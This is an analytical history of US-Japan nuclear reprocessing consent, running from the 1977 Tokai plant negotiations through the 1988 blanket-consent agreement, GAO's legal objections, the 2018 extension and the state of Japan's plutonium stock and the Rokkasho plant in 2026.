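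## Tokai: Japan asks permission to start a finished plant, 1977 to 1987

Japan's 1968 agreement with the United States had almost the same reprocessing clause as India's. Japan could reprocess American fuel in its own plants once the two governments had jointly determined that safeguards would work there. In 1977 Japan was about to start its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, and needed that determination. The Carter administration was reluctant, but it could not leave Japan waiting for years as it did India, because the plant was finished and Japan was one of its most important allies. It consented to the reprocessing of limited amounts of fuel for short periods, and Japan had to keep asking for further consent until a new agreement took effect in 1988.

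### The position in 1977

Until about the 1970s Japan bought nearly all its enriched uranium from the United States, according to *Study on the Effect of the U.S. Non-proliferation Policy* (Yamamura, Suda and colleagues, 2014), a history from Japan's atomic energy agency. Without American consent, Tokai would have had little fuel to reprocess. Japan had objected to the clause during negotiations. The Americans replied that they wanted to keep the right to judge whether safeguards at a Japanese plant would be effective, and both governments then treated that judgment as a technical question. In the late 1960s American officials even urged Japan to build the plant, according to *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a State Department briefing paper from November 1980.

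American policy changed before the plant was ready. President Ford tightened it in October 1976, and a month later his administration asked Japan for talks on the determination. In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and asked other countries to pause theirs. He also called for an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a joint study that he hoped would find ways to produce nuclear power without separating plutonium.

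Japan depended heavily on oil from the Middle East and hoped one day to run power stations on plutonium from its own spent fuel. The plan relied on fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, and Tokai was to supply the plutonium for research on them. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant a matter of life and death. Japanese negotiators also complained of discrimination, because West Germany, another member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, was already reprocessing.

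### The search for a technical answer

The first round of talks, in April 1977, produced no public agreement. Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to Japan's foreign ministry, privately outlined a compromise to American officials. He conceded that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel and suggested that only the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan should work on it. The Americans found this "frankly discriminatory", according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), a commentary on declassified papers.

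Washington had hoped to negotiate with the Europeans first, but Euratom refused. For the second round with Japan, in June, Carter told his negotiators to propose that Tokai use only a process that did not yield pure plutonium. The main candidate was coprocessing, in which the plant leaves some uranium mixed with the plutonium. A thief would have to take more of the product and then separate the plutonium from the uranium.

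Nobody had shown that this was practical at Tokai. From 27 June to 11 July, a joint team of experts compared fourteen alternatives with the original design, and Yamamura and colleagues reproduce the results. Blending equal parts of uranium and plutonium would double the amount a thief needed, but the operators could easily go back to making pure plutonium. A mixture with one part plutonium to a hundred parts uranium gave better protection but was too dilute for breeder fuel. Leaving some radioactive waste in the product would make it hard to steal but also hard to inspect. Many of the changes would have delayed Japan's experimental reactors by five to fourteen years. The team estimated that the extra cost could be about $240 million to $2.2 billion, assuming Japan could not get plutonium elsewhere.

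Meanwhile Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador in Tokyo, warned Carter that a long dispute would badly damage relations with Japan. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits Mansfield with changing Carter's mind. Yamamura and colleagues think the joint study mattered at least as much, and the sequence of events supports them. Mansfield's telegram led Carter to promise Fukuda a compromise, but in August Carter was still unhappy about making an exception for Japan. By then the study had discredited the technical solution he preferred.

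### A limited determination

*Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) set out three choices at the end of July. Japan could use Tokai to test better safeguards, which would cost about $15 million and cause a delay of up to six months. It could run the plant as designed on about 70 tons of fuel and then carry out a major coprocessing experiment. Or it could modify the plant first and use it only for experimental coprocessing. The three officials recommended the second choice, and Carter accepted it.

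They acknowledged that American rights "relate exclusively to judging safeguards effectiveness at Tokai", and that demanding coprocessing from the start would go "far beyond the intent" of the determination. India said much the same about its own clause. American officials therefore understood the narrow reading in 1977, three years before Thomas Pickering cited general policy against reprocessing in his talks with the Indians.

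Smith and colleagues were also not ready to say that safeguards would work at Tokai at full scale, so they proposed a determination for a limited amount of fuel in specified circumstances, with judgment reserved on the rest. This let the United States approve one batch of fuel and keep its power over the next, even though the clause seemed to call for a single yes or no about the plant.

American officials had prepared reasons for making an exception of Tokai, in case other countries asked for the same treatment. Tokai was a small pilot plant, already built, in a country that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its plutonium would be used only for research.

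### "Unless" or "if"

Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, went to Tokyo for the last round, which ran from 29 August to 1 September. The hardest question was what would happen after two years. The Americans wanted Tokai to switch to coprocessing unless both governments agreed that coprocessing was ineffective. The Japanese wanted it to switch only if both agreed that coprocessing was effective. Since either government could withhold its agreement, Washington could have insisted on the change under the American wording, and Tokyo could have avoided it under the Japanese wording.

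Smith asked for permission to concede, and Carter refused. Japan then offered to postpone a plant that would turn Tokai's liquid plutonium nitrate into solid oxide, although it had already paid a West German firm $5 million of the $15 million price. The plant as designed could not have produced mixed oxide, so Smith took the offer as evidence that Japan was keeping coprocessing open as an option. Carter then gave permission, and the delegation learned of it just before the final session.

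The two governments signed the settlement on 12 September 1977, and the plant started ten days later. Japan agreed to:

- run Tokai as designed for two years, on no more than 99 tonnes of spent fuel;
- delay the oxide plant for two years;
- do research on coprocessing and help the IAEA improve safeguards;
- convert Tokai to coprocessing after the two years if both governments found this feasible and effective;
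- make no major move towards another reprocessing plant for two years;
- put off for two years any decision to use plutonium in ordinary light-water reactors.

Japan had accepted limits on its wider plutonium programme in return for a finding about safeguards at one plant. The 1968 clause gave the United States no right to demand those limits directly. American officials also cited these limits when they tried to keep India from reprocessing at Tarapur, arguing that even Japan was holding back.

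### Renewals

INFCE took longer than planned, so the governments extended the arrangement in October 1979 and again in July 1980. Japanese researchers had concluded by then that coprocessing would be hard to run reliably at Tokai. They had more success mixing uranium and plutonium at the later stage, when the liquid becomes oxide, and the 1980 extension let Japan build the postponed plant to use this method. Tokai itself continued to separate pure plutonium.

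For three years the tonnage limit did not restrict the plant, which had reprocessed about 79 tonnes by November 1980. Japan planned a new run of 50 to 70 tonnes for mid-January 1981 and would reach the limit partway through it. Any increase in the limit also had to go before Congress for a waiting period, and according to the State Department's briefing paper, the administration had barely started to decide on one. Department officials feared that Tokai might have to shut down in the middle of the run, with "serious negative implications" for relations with Japan. A week before Carter left office, the two governments agreed on another 50 tonnes. In return, Japan promised to make no major move towards a second plant before 1 June 1981.

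The Reagan administration accepted reprocessing in countries that had advanced nuclear programmes and that it did not consider a proliferation risk. The National Security Archive's *US Japan Negotiations over Reprocessing Plutonium Use* (2019) records that Mansfield, still the ambassador, called the American restrictions a "thorn in the Japanese side", and that Senator John Glenn opposed an exception for Japan. In October 1981 the United States allowed Tokai to run at up to its design capacity of 210 tonnes a year while the two countries worked out a lasting arrangement, which they were supposed to finish by the end of 1984. They missed that date and extended the permission in 1984, 1985 and 1986, the last time to the end of 1987.

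### Asking shipment by shipment

Japanese utilities were also sending spent fuel to Britain and France, and each shipment needed American approval. Shea, who ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's international office, passed on the State Department's account of the policy to the commissioners in *Executive Branch Views on International Safeguards and Reprocessing Questions* (1978). Carter had ordered a strong presumption against approval. The applicant had to show a clear need, usually that a reactor was running out of storage space. The United States also had to hold a veto over later transfers of the plutonium, and no approval could imply a promise of more. On these terms, the United States let 42 fuel assemblies go to Britain from the Tsuruga power station.

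The Tokyo Electric Power Company made the first such request under the 1978 Act, on a form the Japanese embassy signed on 16 February 1978. The company wanted to send Britain 126 fuel assemblies from its Fukushima No. 1 station, containing about 24 tonnes of uranium and 118 kg of plutonium, or nearly 15 significant quantities. The British would not reprocess them for about ten years.

According to *Pending Retransfer from Japan to the UK for Reprocessing* (Shea, 1978), the reactor's pond had 820 spaces, and the company had to keep 548 free in case it needed to empty the whole reactor. Spent fuel and defective parts already filled 269 of the remaining 272, and another 144 assemblies were due to come out at a shutdown in December. Denser racks would add about 400 spaces, but the company feared the work would run late. Energy Department officials asked why the company could not use the neighbouring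 reactors' ponds, change the order of the work or send the fuel to Tokai. They accepted its answers, and Shea's staff recommended approval, though two of the commissioners advised against it.

The department told Congress on 17 August that it intended to give its approval. The waiting period ended on 21 September, but the administration put off its decision because Jonathan Bingham, who chaired a House subcommittee, had written to Carter to object. The House Committee on International Relations' *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1979) records the hearings that Bingham then held. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, testified that American utilities replaced their racks in about two weeks, while Tokyo Electric had allowed three months. He added that the company did not need to reserve space for a full reactor load while the reactor stood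 empty.

His colleague Jacob Scherr raised a legal objection. The department had treated the British plant as an old one, which exempted the request from the strict timely-warning test, although nobody had yet built the part that would handle this fuel. When the hearings opened on 26 September, the request was more than seven months old and the planned shipping date had passed. Kerr and Nikitin count it as the first approval under Section 131, so the administration did eventually approve it.

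Complete records of how many requests Japan made and how long they took are hard to find. The declassified papers describe approvals and delays but mention no outright refusal. TEPCO's *History and current status of reprocessing agreements* reports that the company delivered all of the roughly 1,244 tonnes it had contracted to send to Britain and all of the 630 tonnes for France. This is indirect evidence that any refusals did not stop its programme, although the deliveries to Britain began before 1978 and both series continued after 1988. The British contract alone would have taken about 50 shipments of the size requested in 1978.

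### The argument over trusted allies

By 1979 Smith thought the United States was antagonising its allies for little gain. The National Security Archive's papers show that he proposed "batch or generic authorizations", which would cover several years of reprocessing and plutonium use for breeder research. The United States would be able to interrupt them only for a material breach. Surplus plutonium might be stored under IAEA control.

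Smith expected Japan and Western Europe to reprocess whatever Washington did. They already considered the United States an unreliable supplier, and he needed their help to get full-scope safeguards and tighter export controls accepted elsewhere. He argued that a second plant would give Japan no new capability because it could already separate plutonium at Tokai. Critics called special treatment for allies discriminatory. Smith replied that exporting without discrimination would mean treating "Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany". Richard Holbrooke, the Assistant Secretary of State for East Asia, supported him and warned that refusing to change would seem insensitive to Japan's basic security and economic needs.

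Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff saw no urgency. He wrote in May 1980 that "nobody is hurting", and he suspected that foreign nuclear agencies cared about the issue much more than their governments did. He thought that Smith underrated American leverage. The United States had rights over more than half of the fuel available to the new British and French plants, and over nearly all the fuel for Japan's planned second plant. If it used those rights strictly, the plants would become doubtful investments. If it didn't, he expected three of them to produce a surplus of several hundred tons of plutonium by 2000. Their owners would then be tempted to burn it in ordinary reactors, and other countries would follow.

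Robert Gallucci, who was on the State Department's policy planning staff, disputed that breeder reactors were inevitable. A single fuel load for a breeder would contain enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons. He also feared that abandoning the 1977 policy would make other governments doubt the American commitment to non-proliferation.

Smith worried mainly about who held the plutonium, and Oplinger about how much there would be. Oplinger's concern about quantity was better founded. In 1980 a draft report by Japan's own Atomic Energy Research Institute concluded that Tokai could meet all the country's foreseeable research needs and that Japan should not build a large second plant. By 2017 Japan owned 48 tons of separated plutonium with no clearly defined use. Oplinger's view of American leverage is less convincing. The United States would have had to refuse allies repeatedly to use that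 leverage as he suggested, but within months the administration he served was hurrying to prevent even a short stoppage at Tokai.

Carter let Smith hold exploratory talks in the summer of 1980 but noted that he might not wish to go forward. Atsuhiko Yatabe, a senior Japanese foreign ministry official, told Smith that the second plant "simply had to be pursued". Yatabe could not promise that it would produce no more plutonium than Japan's research reactors needed. Carter's defeat in November ended the initiative.

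### What Washington gained and Tokyo paid

Requests gave American officials information they might not otherwise have had. To show need, Tokyo Electric had to explain how full its ponds were, when its reactors would shut down and why its other options would not work. Each renewal at Tokai also gave Washington a chance to ask for something in return. In the January 1981 deal, for example, Japan agreed to test advanced safeguards instruments and to consult the State Department regularly about them.

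Washington mostly gained delay this way. By the end of 1981 it had let Japan build the oxide plant, run Tokai at full capacity, plan a second plant and continue research on plutonium in light-water reactors. INFCE had not produced the consensus against reprocessing that Carter wanted, and the new administration no longer shared his aim. The United States could draw out its consent for as long as it liked, but the extra time was of little use once its own policy had changed.

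Japan's main difficulty was uncertainty. Its utilities negotiated contracts with the British and French for 1982 to 1990, and Japan had to pay 27 per cent of the cost of building the new European plants. The State Department told the parties that they signed at their own financial risk and should not presume it would approve the shipments. Mansfield predicted "another major confrontation" if Japan needed its plutonium back from Europe for its breeders and the United States withheld permission. He also called the repeated requests "rather embarrassing" for the Japanese.

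Tokai's operators had a similar problem in the mid-1980s, when the plant's permission lasted only a year at a time. In January 1987 negotiators agreed to replace this arrangement with "blanket consent", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact*.

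## The 1988 agreement with Japan: consent given thirty years in advance

In November 1987 the United States and Japan signed a new nuclear agreement containing the blanket consent that their negotiators had settled on that January. It took effect in July 1988 and approved Japanese reprocessing for thirty years, at plants in Japan, Britain and France and at Japanese plants not yet built. The United States was under no deadline, since the 1968 agreement would have lasted until 2003. Congress's audit office concluded that the new agreement did not meet the requirements of US law, and a majority of each chamber's foreign affairs committee asked President Reagan to renegotiate it. Reagan did not renegotiate, and Congress failed to block the agreement.

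### The right and the consent

The main treaty, the *Agreement for Cooperation* (1987), contains the consent right that Congress demanded in 1978. Under Article 5, Japan may reprocess US-obligated material "if the parties agree". Articles 3 and 4 set the same condition for storing separated plutonium and for sending material abroad. But Article 11 requires the two governments to make separate arrangements that satisfy these conditions "on a long-term, predictable and reliable basis". Reagan sent the first such arrangement, the Implementing Agreement, to Congress together with the treaty. In it, the United States consented to reprocessing under Article 5 for as long as the treaty lasted.

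The 1988 treaty strengthened the American right on paper. The joint determination of 1968 concerned only whether safeguards would work, whereas Article 5 of the new treaty sets no limit on the reasons for withholding consent. The new treaty also covers material that Japan already held under the old one. Article 16 keeps the consent right in force even if the treaty ends, which settles for Japan the question that India and the United States disputed in 1993. But the United States also agreed not to use this right for thirty years.

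A set of agreed minutes restricted the right further. The two governments promised to apply the articles on storage, transfer and reprocessing in a way that avoided "hampering, delay or undue interference" in each other's nuclear activities. They also promised not to use those articles to interfere with each other's nuclear policy or to seek commercial advantage. In 1977 President Carter had obtained limits on Japan's whole plutonium programme in return for a finding about Tokai. Under the minutes, Japan could have rejected such a demand as a misuse of the treaty.

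### What the United States approved

GAO reproduced the Implementing Agreement in its legal opinion. The first article approves four main activities in advance:

- reprocessing at listed plants, and changing the form of the plutonium there, for example into reactor fuel;
- storing separated plutonium at listed facilities;
- sending spent fuel from listed reactors to listed plants, including Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France;
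- bringing the plutonium back from Europe in shipments of 2 kg or more, after written notice.

Laboratories received smaller permissions. Each designated facility may reprocess material containing up to 500 grams of plutonium a year, for instance.

The consent depends on which annex a facility appears in. Annex 1 originally listed the Tokai, Sellafield and La Hague plants. Annex 2 listed other places that held separated plutonium, such as the Joyo experimental breeder. Annex 3 listed the power reactors whose spent fuel could go to the plants in Annex 1. Annex 4 covered facilities Japan was planning or building, including reprocessing plants. Annex 5 sets out security rules for plutonium shipments.

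When Japan finishes a reprocessing plant, it moves the plant from Annex 4 to Annex 1 by notifying the American government in writing. In the notice, Japan gives the plant's owner, location, capacity and starting date, and confirms that it will protect the plant adequately and has agreed on safeguards with the IAEA. The United States must acknowledge the notice within 30 days but cannot refuse or set conditions, because its reply is "limited to a statement that such notification has been received". A plant in a third country is added to Annex 1 only if both governments agree.

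The United States kept limited control over the safeguards. Japan's notice must also confirm that the plant's safeguards follow a "safeguards concept", a set of accounting principles agreed by the two governments for that type of plant. If no concept exists, Japan needs American agreement to one, but both governments must try to settle it early enough to avoid delaying the plant. A plant whose safeguards match those at a similar listed plant needs no new concept.

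The two governments had agreed on a safeguards concept for reprocessing plants in diplomatic notes attached to the treaty. In *Testimony*, Milhollin (1988) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the concept's wording was too loose to keep a plant off the list. Operators might introduce better accounting techniques, but only "to the extent that undue interference in plant operation is avoided". The United States had therefore given up most of its influence over safeguards at future reprocessing plants before Japan built them.

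Japan must also notify the United States of each international transfer, before the shipment or as soon as possible afterwards. Before plutonium returns from Europe, Japan must describe the security measures in writing and confirm that they meet Annex 5. The two governments exchange inventories of US-obligated material every year. Japan has to make these reports, but it no longer has to show a need, as Tokyo Electric did in 1978 by describing its crowded storage pond.

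### The suspension clause

Under Article 3 of the Implementing Agreement, either government may suspend its consent in whole or in part, but only to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its national security. The increase must result from "exceptional cases", such as withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a material breach of that treaty, of an IAEA safeguards agreement or of either of the two bilateral agreements.

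Only "the highest levels of government" may decide to suspend, and only in "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern". The American government would first have to consult Japan about the facts and whether a suspension was necessary. It would have to consider the economic effects and try "to the maximum extent possible" to avoid disrupting nuclear trade and the running of the plants. It could suspend only as much as it needed to, for as short a time as possible, while dealing with the problem "in a manner acceptable to the parties", a phrase that seems to give Japan a say in the remedy. The United States would then have to keep the situation under review and lift the suspension as soon as it could.

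Japan's plants would not necessarily stop, because the two governments could still approve particular activities case by case. For material Japan had received under the 1968 agreement, the United States would regain only the rights it had held under that agreement.

Greenberg calls the clause "essentially unworkable". Milhollin thought it had no legal significance, because every example in it would breach the agreement and international law already allowed the United States to suspend its own performance after a serious breach. He went a little too far, since the examples follow the words "such as". The clause might therefore also cover a grave danger that involved no breach, such as proof that Japanese ministers were preparing to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

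Milhollin's argument about how a suspension would work in practice was stronger. The United States would have to show that something extremely serious had happened. If Japan disagreed, it could treat the suspension as a breach and stop meeting its own obligations. The two governments could ask a third party to decide, but only if both agreed. Under case-by-case consent, the United States could decline a request before any problem arose, without breaching any agreement.

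### The narrower Nordic consents

The Reagan administration had first used advance consent where the risk was smaller. Its agreements with Sweden and Norway in 1984 and Finland in 1985 gave advance consent to reprocessing only in Britain and France. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, so reprocessing there did not bring another country closer to a bomb. Returning the plutonium required a further American approval, with notice to Congress and the public.

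Congress did not challenge these agreements, but Senator Alan Cranston, two members of the House and six public interest organisations sued the administration. In *Cranston v. Reagan* (1985), a federal district court dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one that judges leave to the President and Congress. The court did not decide whether the 1978 Act allowed advance consent, and the plaintiffs did not appeal. The ruling gave opponents of the Japanese agreement little reason to expect help from judges two years later.

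### GAO's case against the agreement

Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked GAO in January 1988 whether the advance consent given to Japan was lawful. GAO replied on 29 February that it did not object to advance consent in itself. The Act did not specify which document must contain an approval, and it did not expressly require a separate review of every batch of fuel. Congress had apparently expected such reviews, but GAO did not think the evidence of this was enough to make them a legal requirement.

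GAO insisted that an approval inside a cooperation agreement must satisfy both Section 123, which governs agreements, and Section 131, which governs later approvals. Otherwise officials could avoid the tests in Section 131 by putting the approval in the agreement. In GAO's view, the Nordic consents met this requirement because they were limited and left the United States a later decision about the plutonium.

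The consent given to Japan failed under both sections. Japan gave the guarantee that Section 123 requires, but the United States gave its approval at the same time, covering nearly everything for the life of the agreement. GAO thought this left the guarantee without practical effect. The United States could monitor what Japan did and suspend its consent in an extreme case, but Congress had wanted officials to decide before the reprocessing took place.

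Section 131 required the Secretaries of Energy and State to judge the risk of proliferation, and GAO did not believe that anyone could do so with confidence for a thirty-year period. Japan's technical abilities, the time it would need to make a weapon, the quality of safeguards and its relations with the United States could all change. The consent covered plants that did not exist, and it covered the return of plutonium from Europe before anyone had chosen the route or designed the casks.

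GAO's argument from Section 131 is stronger than the one from Section 123. A blanket consent given in 1988 is literally a "prior approval" of reprocessing in 2010, so the wording of Section 123 does not clearly exclude it. Section 131, however, requires officials to compare the risk after reprocessing with the risk at the time of the request. They can do this for next year's fuel, but for a plant that will open in twenty years, they know only the risk at the time of the request. Milhollin likewise argued that such a finding is valid only while the information behind it is current.

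### The State and Energy Departments' defence

The two departments accepted that the consent had to meet the standards of Section 131 and maintained that it did. They had carried out a timely-warning analysis. They argued that the law did not specify what information the analysis should include, so they could consider a broad range of technical, political and other factors.

The departments conceded that Japan was an advanced industrial country with enough nuclear material for a bomb, and that it had or could obtain most of the technology. But it would still have to reassign key scientists and acquire special equipment and production facilities that Japanese suppliers could not provide. The departments expected the United States to notice these steps, or a change in Japanese politics or trade, in time to respond. They expected IAEA safeguards to provide further warning.

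This was a reasonable account of Japan in 1987, but GAO wanted political signs to supplement, not replace, an estimate of how fast Japan could build a weapon. It also doubted that the account would hold for thirty years.

Milhollin also pointed out that the agreement did not require Japan to remain an ally. If American officials saw warning signs, such as a new Japanese government that wanted to end the alliance, he thought the United States would have no right to act until Japan broke a promise, perhaps by diverting plutonium. The suspension clause leaves more room to act than he allowed, but its threshold is so high that officials might well hesitate until the warning was no longer useful.

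The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which assessed the agreement's proliferation risks for the President, also defended it. The agency argued that advance consent did not frustrate congressional review, because Congress had up to 90 days to examine a whole agreement but only 15 days to examine a single reprocessing approval. GAO answered that the longer review would happen only once in thirty years, while the shorter one would happen with each new request.

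### Conditions agreed in advance, with a quick decision each time

GAO recognised that Japan needed predictable terms for a long-term programme. It recommended the middle option in Section 131, under which the agreement would set the conditions and the United States would still decide each request, but more quickly.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saw "no substantive difference" between GAO's method and a consent that lasted as long as Japan kept to the same conditions. The two did differ, though Japan might have noticed little difference in an ordinary year. Under GAO's method, American officials would have had to check the conditions and notify Congress before Japan separated the plutonium. Under the Implementing Agreement, Japan could go ahead, and the executive alone would decide whether anything had gone wrong. GAO's method would also have let the United States respond to changed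 circumstances by declining the next request, without accusing Japan of anything, so it would not have given Japanese utilities the complete certainty they wanted.

### Why Congress did not stop it

The agreement met wide opposition, including from the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to support it, partly because it gave advance approval for future plutonium plants. According to Milhollin, the commission was concerned that 200–300 kg of plutonium, or at least 25 significant quantities, could remain unaccounted for each year. The commission also questioned whether an exchange of notes was enough to show that material at a new plant would stay in peaceful use.

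Fifteen members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and 23 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote to Reagan in December 1987. They asked him to renegotiate the agreement or to resubmit it with a formal exemption from the requirements it did not meet. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it, so the agreement's supporters would have had to win a vote if Reagan had resubmitted it this way. The Senate committee made the same demand in a resolution in January.

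Reagan was free to ignore them. When Congress last revised the procedure, in 1985, a report on the bill said that a President would be expected to seek an exemption if either committee thought one necessary, but GAO found that this did not bind him. Because Reagan maintained that the agreement met all nine requirements, it would take effect unless Congress enacted a joint resolution against it. Both chambers would have had to pass the resolution, then pass it again by two-thirds if he vetoed it.

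The Senate debated the agreement on 21 March 1988. Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor of the 1978 Act, led the opposition, citing GAO's opinion and a similar analysis by his aide Leonard Weiss. The Senate rejected the resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30. A narrow win would probably not have blocked the agreement, because the president could have vetoed the resolution. Opponents therefore needed a majority large enough to override a veto, on a vote against an agreement with a close ally.

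### What the United States gave up

Milhollin estimated in 1988 that the United States had consent rights over more than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium and that this share would stay at or above 75 per cent until the next century. Japan therefore could not use plutonium on a large scale without American agreement. But he also testified that the United States had granted every request Japan had made, so the value of the old right lay mainly in the conditions that American officials could attach.

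His best example was a shipment in the early 1980s. Japan planned to bring 250 kg of plutonium home from France through the Strait of Malacca, where pirates operated, on a freighter with one or two guards. Although the plan met the international security guideline, the United States used its consent right to delay the shipment until Japanese, American and French warships could escort it and satellites could watch it.

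Milhollin feared that the new agreement would end this kind of influence, because the United States could no longer withhold consent if Japan declined to install better accounting equipment or guard its plutonium more closely. He exaggerated the loss of influence over shipments. Annex 5 required plutonium to travel by air under strict rules, and he thought that if no cask proved safe for air transport, only the weak international guideline would apply. But Japan needed American agreement to change Annex 5, and separate American consent for each shipment that did not follow it. His point holds better for plants inside Japan, where the United States kept no comparable check.

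Congress and the public would also no longer get notice of each approval. Other countries would expect the same treatment as Japan, and Milhollin named South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland, where the United States had rights over at least three-quarters of the plutonium. The United States had already used those rights to discourage the Swiss from selling a heavy-water plant to South Africa. Milhollin thought it gained only better accounts from new Japanese plants and tighter security for air shipments, both of which it could have demanded under the old agreement.

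Milhollin left out the administration's main aim, which was good relations with Japan. He also gave little weight to the treaty's legal improvements, such as a consent right that continues after the treaty ends. Still, it is hard to find a practical control over Japanese reprocessing that the United States gained in 1988.

### The plutonium stock

Milhollin predicted that Japan would separate about 40 tonnes of plutonium by 1995 and could separate more than 80 tonnes by 2000, but would need only about 10 tonnes for reactor fuel. The plutonium accumulated more slowly than he predicted, but Japan did end up with a surplus. It never built a commercial breeder reactor, which was to be the main use for the plutonium, and British and French plants kept reprocessing its spent fuel. *Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again* (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2018) put the stock at about 45 tonnes,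 about 10 of them in Japan. Victor Gilinsky was the commissioner who had opposed sending fuel to Tarapur in 1980, and he and Henry Sokolski wanted Japan to stop reprocessing altogether.

Critics treated Japan's plutonium stock as proof that GAO had been right and that the blanket consent had increased the risk of proliferation. The stock is good evidence that the Secretaries could not foresee thirty years of events, but it doesn't show that case-by-case consent would have kept the stock small. Japanese utilities had signed their large European contracts before 1988, and the United States had approved every request until then. At most, continued requests would have let American officials ask repeatedly what the plutonium was for as the breeder programme failed.

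The total has hardly changed since 2018. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, the same as a year earlier and equal to 5,550 significant quantities. Britain held 21.7 tonnes of it, France 12.8 tonnes and Japan 9.9 tonnes. More than three-quarters of the stock was in countries that already have nuclear weapons, which makes it less of a concern than if Japan held it all. During 2025 Japan neither separated any plutonium nor used any in a reactor, but it received 1.3 tonnes from France in finished fuel for the Takahama power station.

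### The extension of 2018

The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government asked to renegotiate it, so it continued automatically. The Japan Times reported that either side could now end it with six months' notice. In June, Taro Kono, Japan's foreign minister, had called nuclear cooperation with the United States "unstable", probably with this change in mind.

According to Gilinsky and Sokolski, American officials had privately pressed Japan earlier that month to reduce its plutonium stock. In July the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, published principles that committed Japan to doing so. The timing suggests the American pressure had some effect, especially since Japan had reason to worry about the agreement's future. But Japan was also answering criticism at home and from other countries, and the commission has presented the policy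 as part of Japan's own principle of holding no plutonium without a purpose.

The policy is sometimes described as a cap, but it is a loose one. When the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) restated it in March 2026, it asked operators to balance supply with demand and to keep the stock to "the minimum necessary". It gave no limit in tonnes. Its own forecast, which covers Japanese fiscal years ending in March, has the stock falling slightly and then rising above its present level:

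| Fiscal year | Plutonium separated (tonnes) | Plutonium used (tonnes) | Stock at end of year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | up to 0.6 | 0.7 | up to 43.6 |
| 2028 | up to 1.4 | 0 | up to 45.0 |

The commission calls this increase temporary, because it takes about four years to turn separated plutonium into fuel and deliver it to a power station. But the longer-term figures make a reduction look less likely. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), Japan's new reprocessing plant is due to separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year from fiscal 2030. To keep the stock from growing, Japanese reactors would then have to use more than four times as much plutonium each year as the utilities plan to use in 2026.

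### Rokkasho in late 2026

These forecasts depend on Japan's large second plant, at Rokkasho in the north, which American officials had tried to delay around 1980. Japan is now dismantling the Tokai plant, so it has no operating reprocessing plant. According to Suzuki's *Rokkasho redux* (2023), construction at Rokkasho began in 1993, and the builders expected to finish in 1997. Tests between 2006 and 2008 revealed technical problems.

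The operator of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has postponed its completion 27 times. In August 2024 the company delayed it by about two and a half years because Japan's nuclear safety regulator had raised serious questions, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). Many of the questions concerned the model of the ground under the plant, which the company needs for its earthquake design.

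The current deadline for completing the plant is the end of March 2027. The governor of Aomori, where the plant stands, said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted on the date, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The company finished presenting its case to the regulator in June 2026, according to a headline in Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). In September there was still no clear path to completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), reprinted from the Japan Times. Even if the company meets the deadline, it does not plan to separate any plutonium until the second half of fiscal 2027.

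Japan's safety regulator has therefore held up Rokkasho for much longer than the United States held up Tokai. It can do this because the plant may not start until the regulator is satisfied, and nobody gave the plant a thirty-year approval in advance. The American government, by contrast, had agreed to the reprocessing five years before construction began.

Japan also has a growing practical reason to want the plant. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reported that storage pools at three Japanese power stations will be full within five years. One pool at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station was already 88 per cent full. If the United States withdrew its consent now, Japan could say, as Tokyo Electric did in 1978, that it had nowhere to put the fuel.

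### Influence without a right to refuse

There is no sign that the United States has ever used the suspension clause. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) and Greenberg (2019) mention no suspension, though as critics they would have had good reason to discuss one. Japan has given no obvious ground for suspension. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use during the previous year.

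Since 2018 the United States has had a simpler option than suspension, which is to end the agreement on six months' notice without showing that anything exceptional has happened. The Implementing Agreement lasts only as long as the main treaty, so the blanket consent would appear to end with it. The consent right in Article 5 would survive, and Japan would then need approval for each new batch of US-obligated fuel. Japan could object that Article 11 also survives and obliges the United States to make new long-term arrangements, and the text does not settle this question.

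Ending the agreement would also remove the legal basis for major American nuclear exports to Japan and cause a serious quarrel with an ally. Threatening to end it is probably more useful than ending it, and the threat may have helped in 2018. But such private pressure works only when senior American officials choose to apply it. Under case-by-case consent, each Japanese request brought the subject to their attention.

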